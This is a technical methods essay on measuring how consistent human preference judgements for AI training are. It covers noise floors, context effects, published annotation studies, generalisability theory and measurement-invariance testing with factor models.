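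The tester repeats some items within each context to measure the noise floor, which is how much judgements vary when the context stays the same. The time between repeats should match the time between contexts. If annotators repeat an item after ten minutes but switch contexts after a week, they will remember more of their earlier answers in the repeats, and the tester will mistake the effect of forgetting for an effect of context.

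A tester could ask every annotator to judge every pair twice in each context, but four judgements of one pair are a lot to ask. Half as many will do if the tester randomly splits each annotator's pairs among four schedules:

| Schedule | First session | Second session, a week later | Pairs per annotator | Flips measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed repeat | Untimed | Untimed | 20 | Noise floor without the limit |
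| Timed repeat | Timed | Timed | 20 | Noise floor with the limit |
| Switch to timed | Untimed | Timed | 20 | Noise plus context |
| Switch to untimed | Timed | Untimed | 20 | Noise plus context |

Each session contains a timed block of 40 pairs and an untimed block of 40, in random order. The split differs between annotators, so every pair appears in every schedule.

Developers who only want a routine check can do much less. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. To estimate an individual's consistency, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this only identifies those who answer more or less at random. An annotator who flips on 2 of 20 repeats could have a true flip rate anywhere from 3% to 30%.

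### A worked example

Suppose 50 annotators complete the four schedules. They flip on 12% of the pairs in each of the two repeat schedules and on 20% of the pairs that switch context. The tester can attribute only the 8-percentage-point difference to the time limit.

A little algebra shows what the excess measures. Take one annotator and one pair, and let $p$ be the chance that the annotator picks answer A without the limit and $q$ the chance with it. If the two judgements are otherwise independent, the chances of a flip are:

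$$\text{untimed repeat} = 2p(1-p) \qquad \text{timed repeat} = 2q(1-q) \qquad \text{switch} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the switch rate leaves

$$\text{excess} = (p-q)^2$$

This is zero only when the context does not change the annotator's chance of picking A. Over many annotators and pairs, the excess is the average of these squared changes.

If complete reversals account for the whole 8-point excess, preferences reversed in about 10.5% of the choices, not 8%. An annotator whose preference has reversed, and who is as noisy as before, will flip 88% of the time rather than 100%, because an occasional slip hides the reversal. A reversal therefore raises the chance of a flip from 12% to 88%, or by 76 points, and 8/76 is about 10.5%. Smaller shifts in many more choices would produce the same excess.

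The formula also shows why the tester needs repeats in both contexts. Suppose annotators favour the same answer in both, but pick it 94% of the time without a time limit and 85% of the time with one. They will flip on 12% of untimed repeats, 26% of timed repeats and 20% of switches. A tester who measured only the untimed floor would again report an excess of 8 points. Measured against the average of the two floors, 19%, the excess is about 1 point. The time limit made these annotators less consistent but didn't change which answer they favoured.

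The tester next calculates a confidence interval for the excess. The 50 annotators supply 2,000 repeats and 2,000 switches. If all 4,000 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 5.7 to 10.3 points. They aren't independent, because each annotator contributes 80 of them and some people change their choices more than others. It is safer to calculate the excess separately for each annotator and measure how much it varies. If the standard deviation across annotators is 12 points, the standard error is 12/√50, or 1.7 points, and the interval widens to 4.6 to 11.4 points. The time limit clearly changed some choices, but the tester can't tell whether the effect is nearer 5 points or 11. This interval applies only to the pairs in the study. To generalise to new pairs, the tester has to allow for variation among pairs as well, for example by recalculating the excess many times on random resamples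 of both annotators and pairs.

The same standard deviation, which a small pilot can supply, gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of a given size at the usual 5% level, the tester needs roughly

$$\text{annotators} = \left( \frac{2.8 \times \text{standard deviation}}{\text{smallest excess worth detecting}} \right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting an excess of 8 points takes 18 annotators, and detecting an excess of 3 takes 126. Recruiting more people helps more than giving each person more pairs. Doubling the number of annotators narrows the confidence interval by 29%, while doubling the pairs per annotator narrows it by only about 12%, because more pairs reduce the noise in each person's score but not the real differences between people.

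### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Hardly anyone has collected preference data for AI in this way, so researchers have looked for accidental repeats in existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, in which people rated AI models' replies in conversation, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it is about one standard deviation of such differences. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

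Neither percentage is a noise floor. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, all but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have scored the two replies differently because one was better. An appendix to the paper supports this suspicion with a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, where about 55% were inconsistent and the rate was nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. If differences between the prompts caused the inconsistency, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more alike.

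When the AI model had to match as well as the prompt and reply, 44 pairs remained. These are real repeats, with an average gap of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand into four kinds.

| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| The annotator constructed a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
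| The annotator was confused or careless | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| The annotator had a real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The "Hello" ratings are hard to explain as considered views. But the 44 cases are in the table because their scores differed by 15 points or more. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats annotators agreed on, so the 44 could be most of the repeats in PRISM or a tiny fraction of them. We therefore can't conclude that 57% of PRISM ratings have no preference behind them, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate such base rates.

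They also report that content predicted the category, with all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk falling under "no preference". That result partly follows from the coding method, because the coders used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible and judged that nobody could have one about a greeting.

### Changes of wording

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but some of its prompts make much the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent, and 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a score of 100 to one request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

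| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators | Average harm ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a reactor | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Averaging over 91 people should cancel out most random slips, so the 15-point gap between the reactor prompts probably comes from the prompts themselves rather than noise. But the gap may still reflect a real difference in meaning. One prompt asks how to override the controls and the other asks how to maximise the power output, and an annotator could reasonably find the second less malicious. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

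For the app prompts, nearly as many annotators gave widely separated scores, but the averages are almost identical. The wording may have raised some annotators' scores and lowered others', or the annotators may have been unsure how harmful such a request is and would have scored the same prompt 30 points apart on another day. Distinguishing these explanations requires having annotators score the same prompt more than once.

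In four further pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating, for instance because it concerned younger children. In 7.9% of cases, annotators instead rated the other prompt higher by more than 15 points. The same limitation applies, since someone who is unsure about both prompts will sometimes reverse them by chance. A follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) shifted a score by 15 points or more.

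### Do consistent annotators see more harm?

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators' ratings are biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators into halves by consistency and found that the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

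To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random. A low ratio means an annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

The measure uses no repeated ratings, and it penalises some careful annotators. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes sharply between them will have a high variance and look inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look consistent.

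A ceiling effect could also produce part of the link. For example, two annotators might agree on the order of five harmful prompts and be equally sure of their views. The severe annotator would score each of these prompts 40 points higher than the lenient one, but the scale stops at 100. Both rate five harmless prompts at 0.

| Annotator | Ratings of the harmful prompts | Variance within the theme | Expected variance | Ratio | Average of all ten ratings |
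|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 2,677 | 0.01 | 49 |
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 250 | 1,472 | 0.17 | 35 |

The severe annotator appears far more consistent, mainly because the limits of the scale kept three of the scores from varying. Dividing by the expected variance doesn't correct for this, and here it exaggerates the effect, because high scores for harmful prompts and zeros for harmless ones increase the expected variance. The example shows the direction of the bias but not its size, since real ratings are much messier and the ratios in PluriHarms were typically not far below 1. Ghafouri and colleagues could check for this bias by measuring consistency on exact repeats, or on prompts that everyone rates near the middle of the scale.

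The number of changed verdicts needs a noise floor too. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts from panels of five annotators, because developers typically use small panels. Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, panels of the more consistent annotators changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones changed it for 11. The study did not compare two sets of panels from the same pool, which would show how many verdicts change by chance. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Averaging over many panels removes much of this randomness, but verdicts on prompts near the dividing line will still change easily.

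### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against taking annotators' answers at face value. They consider the objection that better noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could absorb the inconsistencies. They agree that such models exist, but reply that a single noise model can't distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from a preference that depends on the wording, and that these need different remedies. They add that standard models are poorly suited to errors that all lean towards leniency, but this point is weaker if their way of measuring consistency produced part of the lean.

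Inattention doesn't seem to explain the inconsistencies, which reportedly persist among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably. Demographic and psychological traits also predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by screening out certain types of people. Large datasets average out random errors, but not errors that depend on the conditions under which people answer. Collecting repeats need not cost much, since even a small set would probably be informative.

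Developers may come to rely less on human preferences as they train models on tasks with checkable answers, though human judgements remain important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. It is still unclear how common the problem is in other datasets, how much it harms the finished models, and whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### The same moral choice, ten times

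Deliberately repeating questions gives a much clearer picture of ordinary inconsistency. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants faced 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues ran the study twice and analysed answers only from people who gave at least 300, which left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

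On the three choices that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be easy, people picked the same patient at least 99% of the time. On the three difficult choices in the second study, they picked their usual patient 86% to 88% of the time. The remaining 12% to 14% understates how often two answers disagree, because one unusual answer can differ from many usual ones. Allowing for the spread among participants, a person's answers to a difficult choice differ between any two occasions about one time in five, compared with fewer than one in fifty for the easy choices.

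The switch rate in the worked example was also 20%, which was 8 points above the floor there. For the difficult kidney choices, the floor itself would be 20%.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. Participants' answers were less stable when the model scored the two patients nearly equally. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Accidental clicks don't seem to explain it either, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

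So the noise floor depends on the items as much as on the people. A tester who measures the floor on easy pairs and the effect of context on hard ones will find a large effect even if there is none, so the schedules above assign pairs at random. The kidney figures may be too low for ordinary annotation work, because Boerstler and colleagues dropped sessions in which people failed attention checks, and about a third of the recruits in each study didn't give enough answers to be included.

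### Ratings against rankings

Ratings and comparisons can give different results for the same AI responses, though developers often treat them as two ways of collecting the same information. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test of that assumption. Some annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and others saw two responses side by side and chose the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons.

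The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of comparisons. In another 45% or so, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. With only seven grades, many responses will get the same rating even when annotators could have said which was better.

The 14.2% doesn't show that people contradicted themselves either, because different workers gave the ratings and the comparisons, 13 for each format. Any disagreement could come from the format, differences between workers, or noise. No worker judged the same item twice in the same format, so there is no measure of how much disagreement noise alone would produce within either format.

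The paper does include a rough substitute. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparisons agreed with the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule gives 40.6 points for full agreement plus half of the 45 points where only one format gave a tie, or about 63%. By this measure, agreement between the two formats is about as high as agreement between people using the same format.

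The 62.7% figure is only an approximate benchmark. The comparison between formats uses the verdicts of three people on each side, which should be less noisy than one person's judgement, so if the format made no difference, the verdicts should match somewhat more than 62.7% of the time. There may well be a format effect, but the human data can't establish its size.

Other results in the paper support an effect of format more directly. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, at the setting with the least randomness, so random slips can't explain much of its inconsistency. It still gave inconsistent results in 58% of comparisons, though it picked opposite winners in only 8.9%. They also trained one reward model on its ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the chosen responses by comparison, the reward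 model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. This suggests that an evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same format, but each win rate comes from 553 instructions and could be off by up to four points either way.

A persuasive test would give the same people both formats and repeat each one. It would also check whether preferences shift in a consistent direction between formats, as they did in the reversals among Slovic's gamblers, since random errors don't consistently favor one direction.

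### Failing to notice a swapped answer

Experiments on *choice blindness* provide a more dramatic sign of unstable preferences. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose and see whether they object. Wu (2026) ran one on AI annotation in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

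People pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed, with a 95% interval of 86% to 94%. That interval is probably a little too narrow, because each person contributed four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They were then shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

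This shows that annotators will often defend a choice they didn't make, so a fluent written reason is weak evidence that the recorded choice was considered. Wu never asked them to choose again, and names repeat testing as future work, so we don't know whether their choices would have changed. A person may have a stable preference and still miss the swap because they trust the page, don't reread the text, or don't want to make a fuss. In 34.5% of the swaps, the justification fitted the response the person had originally picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation during the task or afterwards.

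Many of the responses may also have been close in quality, which would make the missed swaps less surprising. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

The procedure also differs from ordinary annotation, where people usually don't write justifications and often keep both responses on screen. The swaps didn't corrupt the labels in Wu's study, because people made each choice before the swap. But a tester shouldn't combine swaps with repeats in data meant for training, because Wu cites earlier work in which people's later choices shifted towards the faces that experimenters had falsely told them they preferred.

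### More than two contexts

The excess flip rate compares two contexts, but a developer may care about several wordings, formats and time limits at once. *Generalisability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, covers them together. It treats each answer as a sample from all the answers a researcher could have collected. The conditions that vary, such as the context and the occasion, are called *facets*, and the analysis splits the variance in the answers among the facets and their combinations.

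Four of the parts matter most for preference data:

- **Item by context** is a shift that everyone shares, as when all annotators like brief answers more in a hurry.
- **Annotator by item** is an individual's taste that survives a change of context.
- **Annotator by item by context** is an individual's taste that changes with the context.
- **The residual** is what varies between repeats, and so plays the part of the noise floor.

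If each annotator answers each item only once in each context, the last two parts can't be separated, so the analyst can't tell someone whose taste depends on the context from someone who is just erratic.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) provides a worked example, though it studies preferences expressed by AI models, not people. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory of past conversations. Each question took five forms, which Hung calls instruments, and each model answered every version five times. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers the other five. The models correspond to annotators, the outcomes to items, and the instruments to contexts.

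The variance was 0.0279 for model by outcome, 0.1963 for model by instrument by outcome, and 0.3279 for the residual. The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of the variance in a model's measured profile of preferences that would carry over to a new set of instruments and repeats:

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{5 \times 5}} = 0.348$$

Averaging over five instruments divides the variance due to the instrument by 5, and averaging over five instruments with five repeats each divides the residual by 25. Researchers conventionally ask for 0.80 when a decision about an individual case depends on the measurement. At 0.80, the stable variance has to be four times the rest, so with five repeats the number of instruments must be

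$$n = 4 \times \frac{0.1963 + 0.3279/5}{0.0279} = 37.5$$

or 38 in practice. Extra repeats can't replace extra instruments. Going from five repeats to ten raises the coefficient only to 0.378, while going from five instruments to ten raises it to 0.516. The same holds for people, and a developer who asks one question a hundred times will learn a great deal about the answers to that question.

The figure of 38 is uncertain because it depends heavily on the stable variance, the smallest and least certain of the three numbers. The study would need 27 instruments if that variance were 0.040 and 53 if it were 0.020. The formula also assumes that new instruments would resemble the present five, two of which are nearly the same test, with a correlation of 0.99.

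Hung found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's changed with the instrument. Some would appear to do so by chance, so Hung also generated 200 artificial datasets in which the instruments made no difference and ran the same analysis on them. In those datasets, the share averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Anyone who applies the method to annotators can run the same check.

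### What public data and disclosures allow

Few public datasets could support any of these analyses. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, variations in wording, or records of when people answered. Even so, each covers only half of the design. Someone could calculate a noise floor from PRISM by counting its exact repeats, including those on which people agreed, but there would be no second context to compare it with. PluriHarms has the same annotators judging different wordings, but it has no noise floor. Bansal and colleagues released human data in two formats, but with different people in each.

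Developers could fill the gap from their own records, or at least describe how they ask raters for their preferences. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) judge RLHF by the standards of survey research, where researchers routinely report how they asked their questions. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, mainly to see how developers select and instruct raters. They conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards in several ways, including whether the questions measure what they should and which population the raters represent. They also find that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose preferences a finished system reflects.

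The documents come from one company, so other developers may disclose more or less. But to test a developer's preference data, an outside researcher has to recreate the original context before changing any of it. That requires the exact instructions, the answer scale, the time allowed and whatever the annotators heard about the purpose of their work.

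## Testing ratings: the configural, metric and scalar models in order

A tester who has ratings of the same AI answers with and without a time limit can test the levels of invariance one at a time. Each level has its own model, which adds a restriction to the previous one, and the tester checks whether the model still fits the data. In the hypothetical study, the answers are the things measured, and the ratings for accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone are indicators of how much annotators value each answer.

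In the version of the study that is easiest to start with, annotators are randomly assigned to work either with or without the limit. The method for this version is *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*. A factor is a latent quantity, and "confirmatory" means that the analyst states beforehand which ratings reflect it.

### The three models

In each session, each criterion follows the straight-line model, with its own intercept and loading. Nobody observes the value, so the analyst tests what the model implies about the ratings. If the errors are unrelated, two criteria vary together only because both reflect the value:

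$$\text{covariance of clarity and tone} = \text{loading}_{\text{clarity}} \times \text{loading}_{\text{tone}} \times \text{variance of the value}$$

Suppose the untimed loadings are 1.0 for accuracy, 0.8 for clarity, 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for tone, and the value has a variance of 1. The covariance is then 0.80 between accuracy and clarity and 0.45 between completeness and tone. The product of these two covariances is 0.36. The other two ways of splitting the four criteria into pairs give the same product (0.90 × 0.40 and 0.50 × 0.72).

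The configural model requires this kind of pattern in both sessions, but each session can have its own loadings and intercepts. The model fails if hurried annotators judge clarity and tone from the first two lines of an answer. Those two ratings then share a source of variation that the other two don't, so their covariance is too high and the products of covariances no longer match.

The metric model makes the loadings equal across the two sessions. Each covariance in the timed session must then equal the untimed one multiplied by the same number. If the variance of the timed values is 20% lower, all six covariances shrink by 20%. But if only the loading for tone falls, the three covariances that involve tone shrink and the other three stay the same.

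The scalar model makes the intercepts equal too. Average ratings can then differ only because the average value differs, and the average rating on each criterion must change in proportion to its loading. If annotators value the answers 0.5 units less, the average rating should fall by 0.5 points for accuracy, 0.4 for clarity, 0.45 for completeness and 0.25 for tone.

The value has no natural unit or zero point, so the analyst has to choose them. Once the loadings are set equal, the two sessions share a unit, and the analyst must estimate the variance of the timed values instead of fixing it at 1. Once the intercepts are also set equal, the sessions share a zero point, and the analyst must estimate the timed average instead of fixing it at 0.

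| Model | Equal in both sessions | Scale | Degrees of freedom | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect the value | Average 0 and variance 1 in each session | 4 | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Variance 1 in the untimed session only, average 0 in each | 7 | Spread of values, and how steeply value rises with something else, such as length |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average 0 and variance 1 in the untimed session only | 10 | Average values |

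The degrees of freedom are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of adjustable values in the model. Each of the two sessions has four averages and ten variances and covariances, which makes 28 in total. The configural model has 24 adjustable values, so it has four degrees of freedom. Sharing four loadings removes four adjustable values and freeing one variance adds one back, so the metric model has three more degrees of freedom. Sharing the intercepts adds another three in the same way.

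Many programs set the unit differently, by fixing one criterion's loading at 1 in both sessions. This assumes that the criterion's true loading is the same in both. If the analyst picks accuracy and its true loading has halved, the other three loadings will seem to have doubled.

### Judging the fit

The chi-square statistic measures how far the averages and covariances in the data are from those the model implies, multiplied by the number of observations. It always rises when the analyst adds restrictions. If the analyst adds three restrictions that are true, chi-square will rise by more than 7.8 only 5% of the time, so a larger increase is evidence against the restrictions.

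With enough data, this test rejects even trivial differences. Suppose all four loadings are 0.8, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the only effect of the time limit is that annotators mark tone 0.15 points lower. With 200 judgements per session, making the intercepts equal raises chi-square by about 8 on average, which is borderline. With 2,000 per session, it rises by about 50. Analysts therefore also use measures that depend less on sample size:

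$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{groups} \times (\chi^2 - df)}{df \times N}}$$

Here $df$ is the degrees of freedom, $N$ is the total number of observations, and the zeros mark a baseline model in which the ratings are unrelated. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 when the model's misfit is no larger than expected by chance and 0 when the model fits no better than the baseline. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies.

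By the usual standards, a model fits well if its CFI is at least .95, its RMSEA is at most .06 and its SRMR is at most .08. Analysts commonly accept a further level of invariance only if CFI falls by no more than .010 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015.

These limits come from simulations, where researchers know whether the measurement is invariant because they created the data. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold tested 20 fit measures on simulated data from two groups and recommended the change in CFI and two less common measures. Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007) found that CFI and RMSEA respond about equally to unequal loadings, intercepts and error variances. SRMR responds more to unequal loadings than to the other two, so a steady SRMR is weak evidence that the intercepts are equal. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were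 not invariant in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* and found that a much stricter CFI limit of .002 seemed to work well.

The same CFI limit can be strict for one dataset and lenient for another. In the example above, the 0.15-point drop in tone lowers CFI by about .006, which is within the .010 limit. If the loadings were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the criteria would be less correlated, the baseline model would fit less badly, and the same drop in tone would lower CFI by about .019, which exceeds the limit. Instead of relying on a general limit, a tester can decide which bias would matter, simulate data with that bias, and see how far CFI falls.

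Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which measure of fit to report. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published tests and found that researchers who reported measures like CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. This may be because those measures are more lenient than chi-square in large samples, but researchers may also report whichever measure gives the answer they want. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (Hayduk, 2016) criticises the habit of not testing the configural model properly. If that model is wrong, a small change in fit at the next step shows only that the next model is about equally wrong.

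### Reading a published table

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini impersonate 331 people of specified ages and genders. Each simulated person answered 25 questions about how competent they felt with digital technology. Cipriani and colleagues then tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way for simulated men and women. They reported RMSEA only for the configural model, and the other three values below are calculated from their chi-squares.

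| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.49 | 520 | .954 | | .083 |
| Equal loadings | 1,151.36 | 539 | .953 | −.001 | .083 |
| Equal intercepts | 1,423.97 | 558 | .932 | −.021 | .097 |
| Equal error variances | 1,455.27 | 583 | .931 | −.001 | .095 |

As *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* points out, the degrees of freedom follow directly from the model and its restrictions, so a reader can check them first. With 25 questions and six factors, sharing the loadings removes 25 adjustable numbers and freeing the variances adds back six, so the degrees of freedom should rise by 19. They rise by 19 at this step and again when the intercepts are shared, so the models are the ones Cipriani and colleagues intended.

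The configural model is usable as a baseline, but its fit is not excellent. Its CFI is good, but its RMSEA is slightly above .080, the highest value that Cipriani and colleagues consider acceptable.

Constraining the loadings to be equal lowers CFI by only .001. Chi-square rises by 36.9 for 19 restrictions. If the loadings were truly equal, a rise this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, though this test is approximate because it subtracts the corrected chi-squares in the table. The loadings may differ a little, but not by enough to matter for most purposes.

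With equal intercepts, CFI falls by .021, about twice the limit, while RMSEA rises by .014, just within its limit. Cipriani and colleagues had said they would accept a level only if both changes were within the limits, so equal intercepts fail by their own rule. They acknowledge "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still count the hypothesis as supported, and they report full invariance across gender in the abstract. A careful reader would compare how men's and women's answers relate to age, for example, but would not compare their average confidence.

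The last row shows almost no further loss of fit. This doesn't show that the intercepts are equal across contexts, because the last model is compared with one that already held them equal and fit worse as a result.

### Two failures with numbers

Suppose hurried annotators become stricter only about tone. They value the answers as much as before, but the intercept for tone falls by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale.

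| Session | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Tone | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Timed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

A developer who looks only at the last column will conclude that annotators thought slightly less of the answers. Collecting more data won't correct this mistake. If each session has 2,000 independent judgements and the average has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so the fall of 0.2 will be clearly statistically significant.

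The scalar model reveals the problem because a single change in value must account for all four averages. If the loadings are equal, the best fit is roughly a drop of 0.2 on every criterion, although tone actually fell by 0.8 and the other three didn't change. Allowing tone a separate intercept in each session, which is called partial invariance, brings the estimated change in value back to zero.

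Now suppose the intercepts stay the same but the loading for completeness falls from 1.0 to 0.5, perhaps because hurried annotators can't tell what an answer has left out. Suppose also that annotators value a thorough answer two units more than a brief one.

| Session | Completeness of the brief answer | Completeness of the thorough answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Timed | 4 | 5 | 1 |

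The gap halves even though annotators value both answers as much as before. A reward model trained on the timed ratings would learn too small a bonus for thoroughness. The test of the metric model detects this because only the covariances involving completeness have shrunk.

But if all four loadings halve, the metric model will fit perfectly, because all the covariances fall to a quarter of their size, as they would if annotators saw half as much difference between the answers. Anchor items, such as a correct one-sentence answer and one with an obvious mistake, can distinguish the two cases. If the gap between their ratings also halves, the time limit has probably compressed the ratings.

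### When the same people rate twice

In the recommended design, the same annotators judge the same answers in both sessions. A two-group model is wrong here because it treats one person's two judgements as if they came from unrelated people. If the two ratings correlate at .6, the real standard error of the difference between sessions is 37% smaller than the two-group model's estimate.

The remedy is a *repeated-measures* or longitudinal factor model. Each row of the data now holds eight ratings, four from each session, and the model has two latent values, one untimed and one timed, which may correlate. The errors for the same criterion may also correlate, because an annotator who finds an answer's jokes irritating will probably mark down its tone both times, regardless of its overall value. The steps are the same as before, and the degrees of freedom are 15, 18 and 21. *Testing for Measurement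 Invariance*, part of the documentation for the program Mplus, describes automatic tests for both kinds of model.

The analyst has to free the average for the timed session in the scalar model. Otherwise the model holds the average equal across both sessions, and a real change in preference will look like a difference in intercepts. *The mediating role of psychological entitlement*, a 2026 study that gave college students the same questionnaires three times, may have left the averages fixed. Equal loadings and equal intercepts should add the same number of degrees of freedom, but they added 16 and 18 for the entitlement questionnaire, and 8 and 10 for the one on prosocial behaviour. Fixing the averages for the second and third occasions would account for the extra two. Any such mistake made little difference here, because CFI hardly changed, but it could easily mislead a tester who expects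 preferences to shift.

Each annotator also rates many answers, so the ratings aren't independent. If differences between annotators account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, 5,000 ratings from 50 people estimate the average only about as precisely as 240 independent ratings would. A chi-square test that ignores this will reject models too often or too rarely, depending on the comparison. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists several remedies, including multilevel models and resampling whole clusters.

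Generous annotators give high marks on all four criteria, which makes the criteria correlate even if every answer is equally good. A single factor will therefore mix up the quality of the answers with the generosity of the annotators. A two-level model separates these by using one factor for how an annotator distinguishes between answers and another for how annotators differ from each other overall.

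The between-person and within-person factors may have different loadings. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies*, which deals with people who report their emotions many times, explains that the between-person factor is then not simply each person's average on the within-person factor. It suggests leaving the variances and covariances between people unrestricted in that case. A simpler approach is to subtract each annotator's average over both sessions from their ratings. Subtracting a separate average for each session would also remove the effect of the time limit.

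### Ratings as ordered categories

The straight-line model treats a rating as a continuous number, but annotators choose one of seven categories. A more realistic model has an underlying response that follows the straight line, and six *thresholds* that divide the range of that response into the seven categories. An annotator gives a 7 when their response is above the highest threshold.

One threshold can move without the others. Suppose hurried annotators still use the lower categories normally but become reluctant to give a 7. Only good answers will lose points, so a linear model will show a lower loading even though the change is in one threshold. Gordon, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups*, recommend converting such differences into probabilities. If equally good answers get a 7 from 50% of unhurried annotators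 and 30% of hurried ones, most readers can see that the difference is large.

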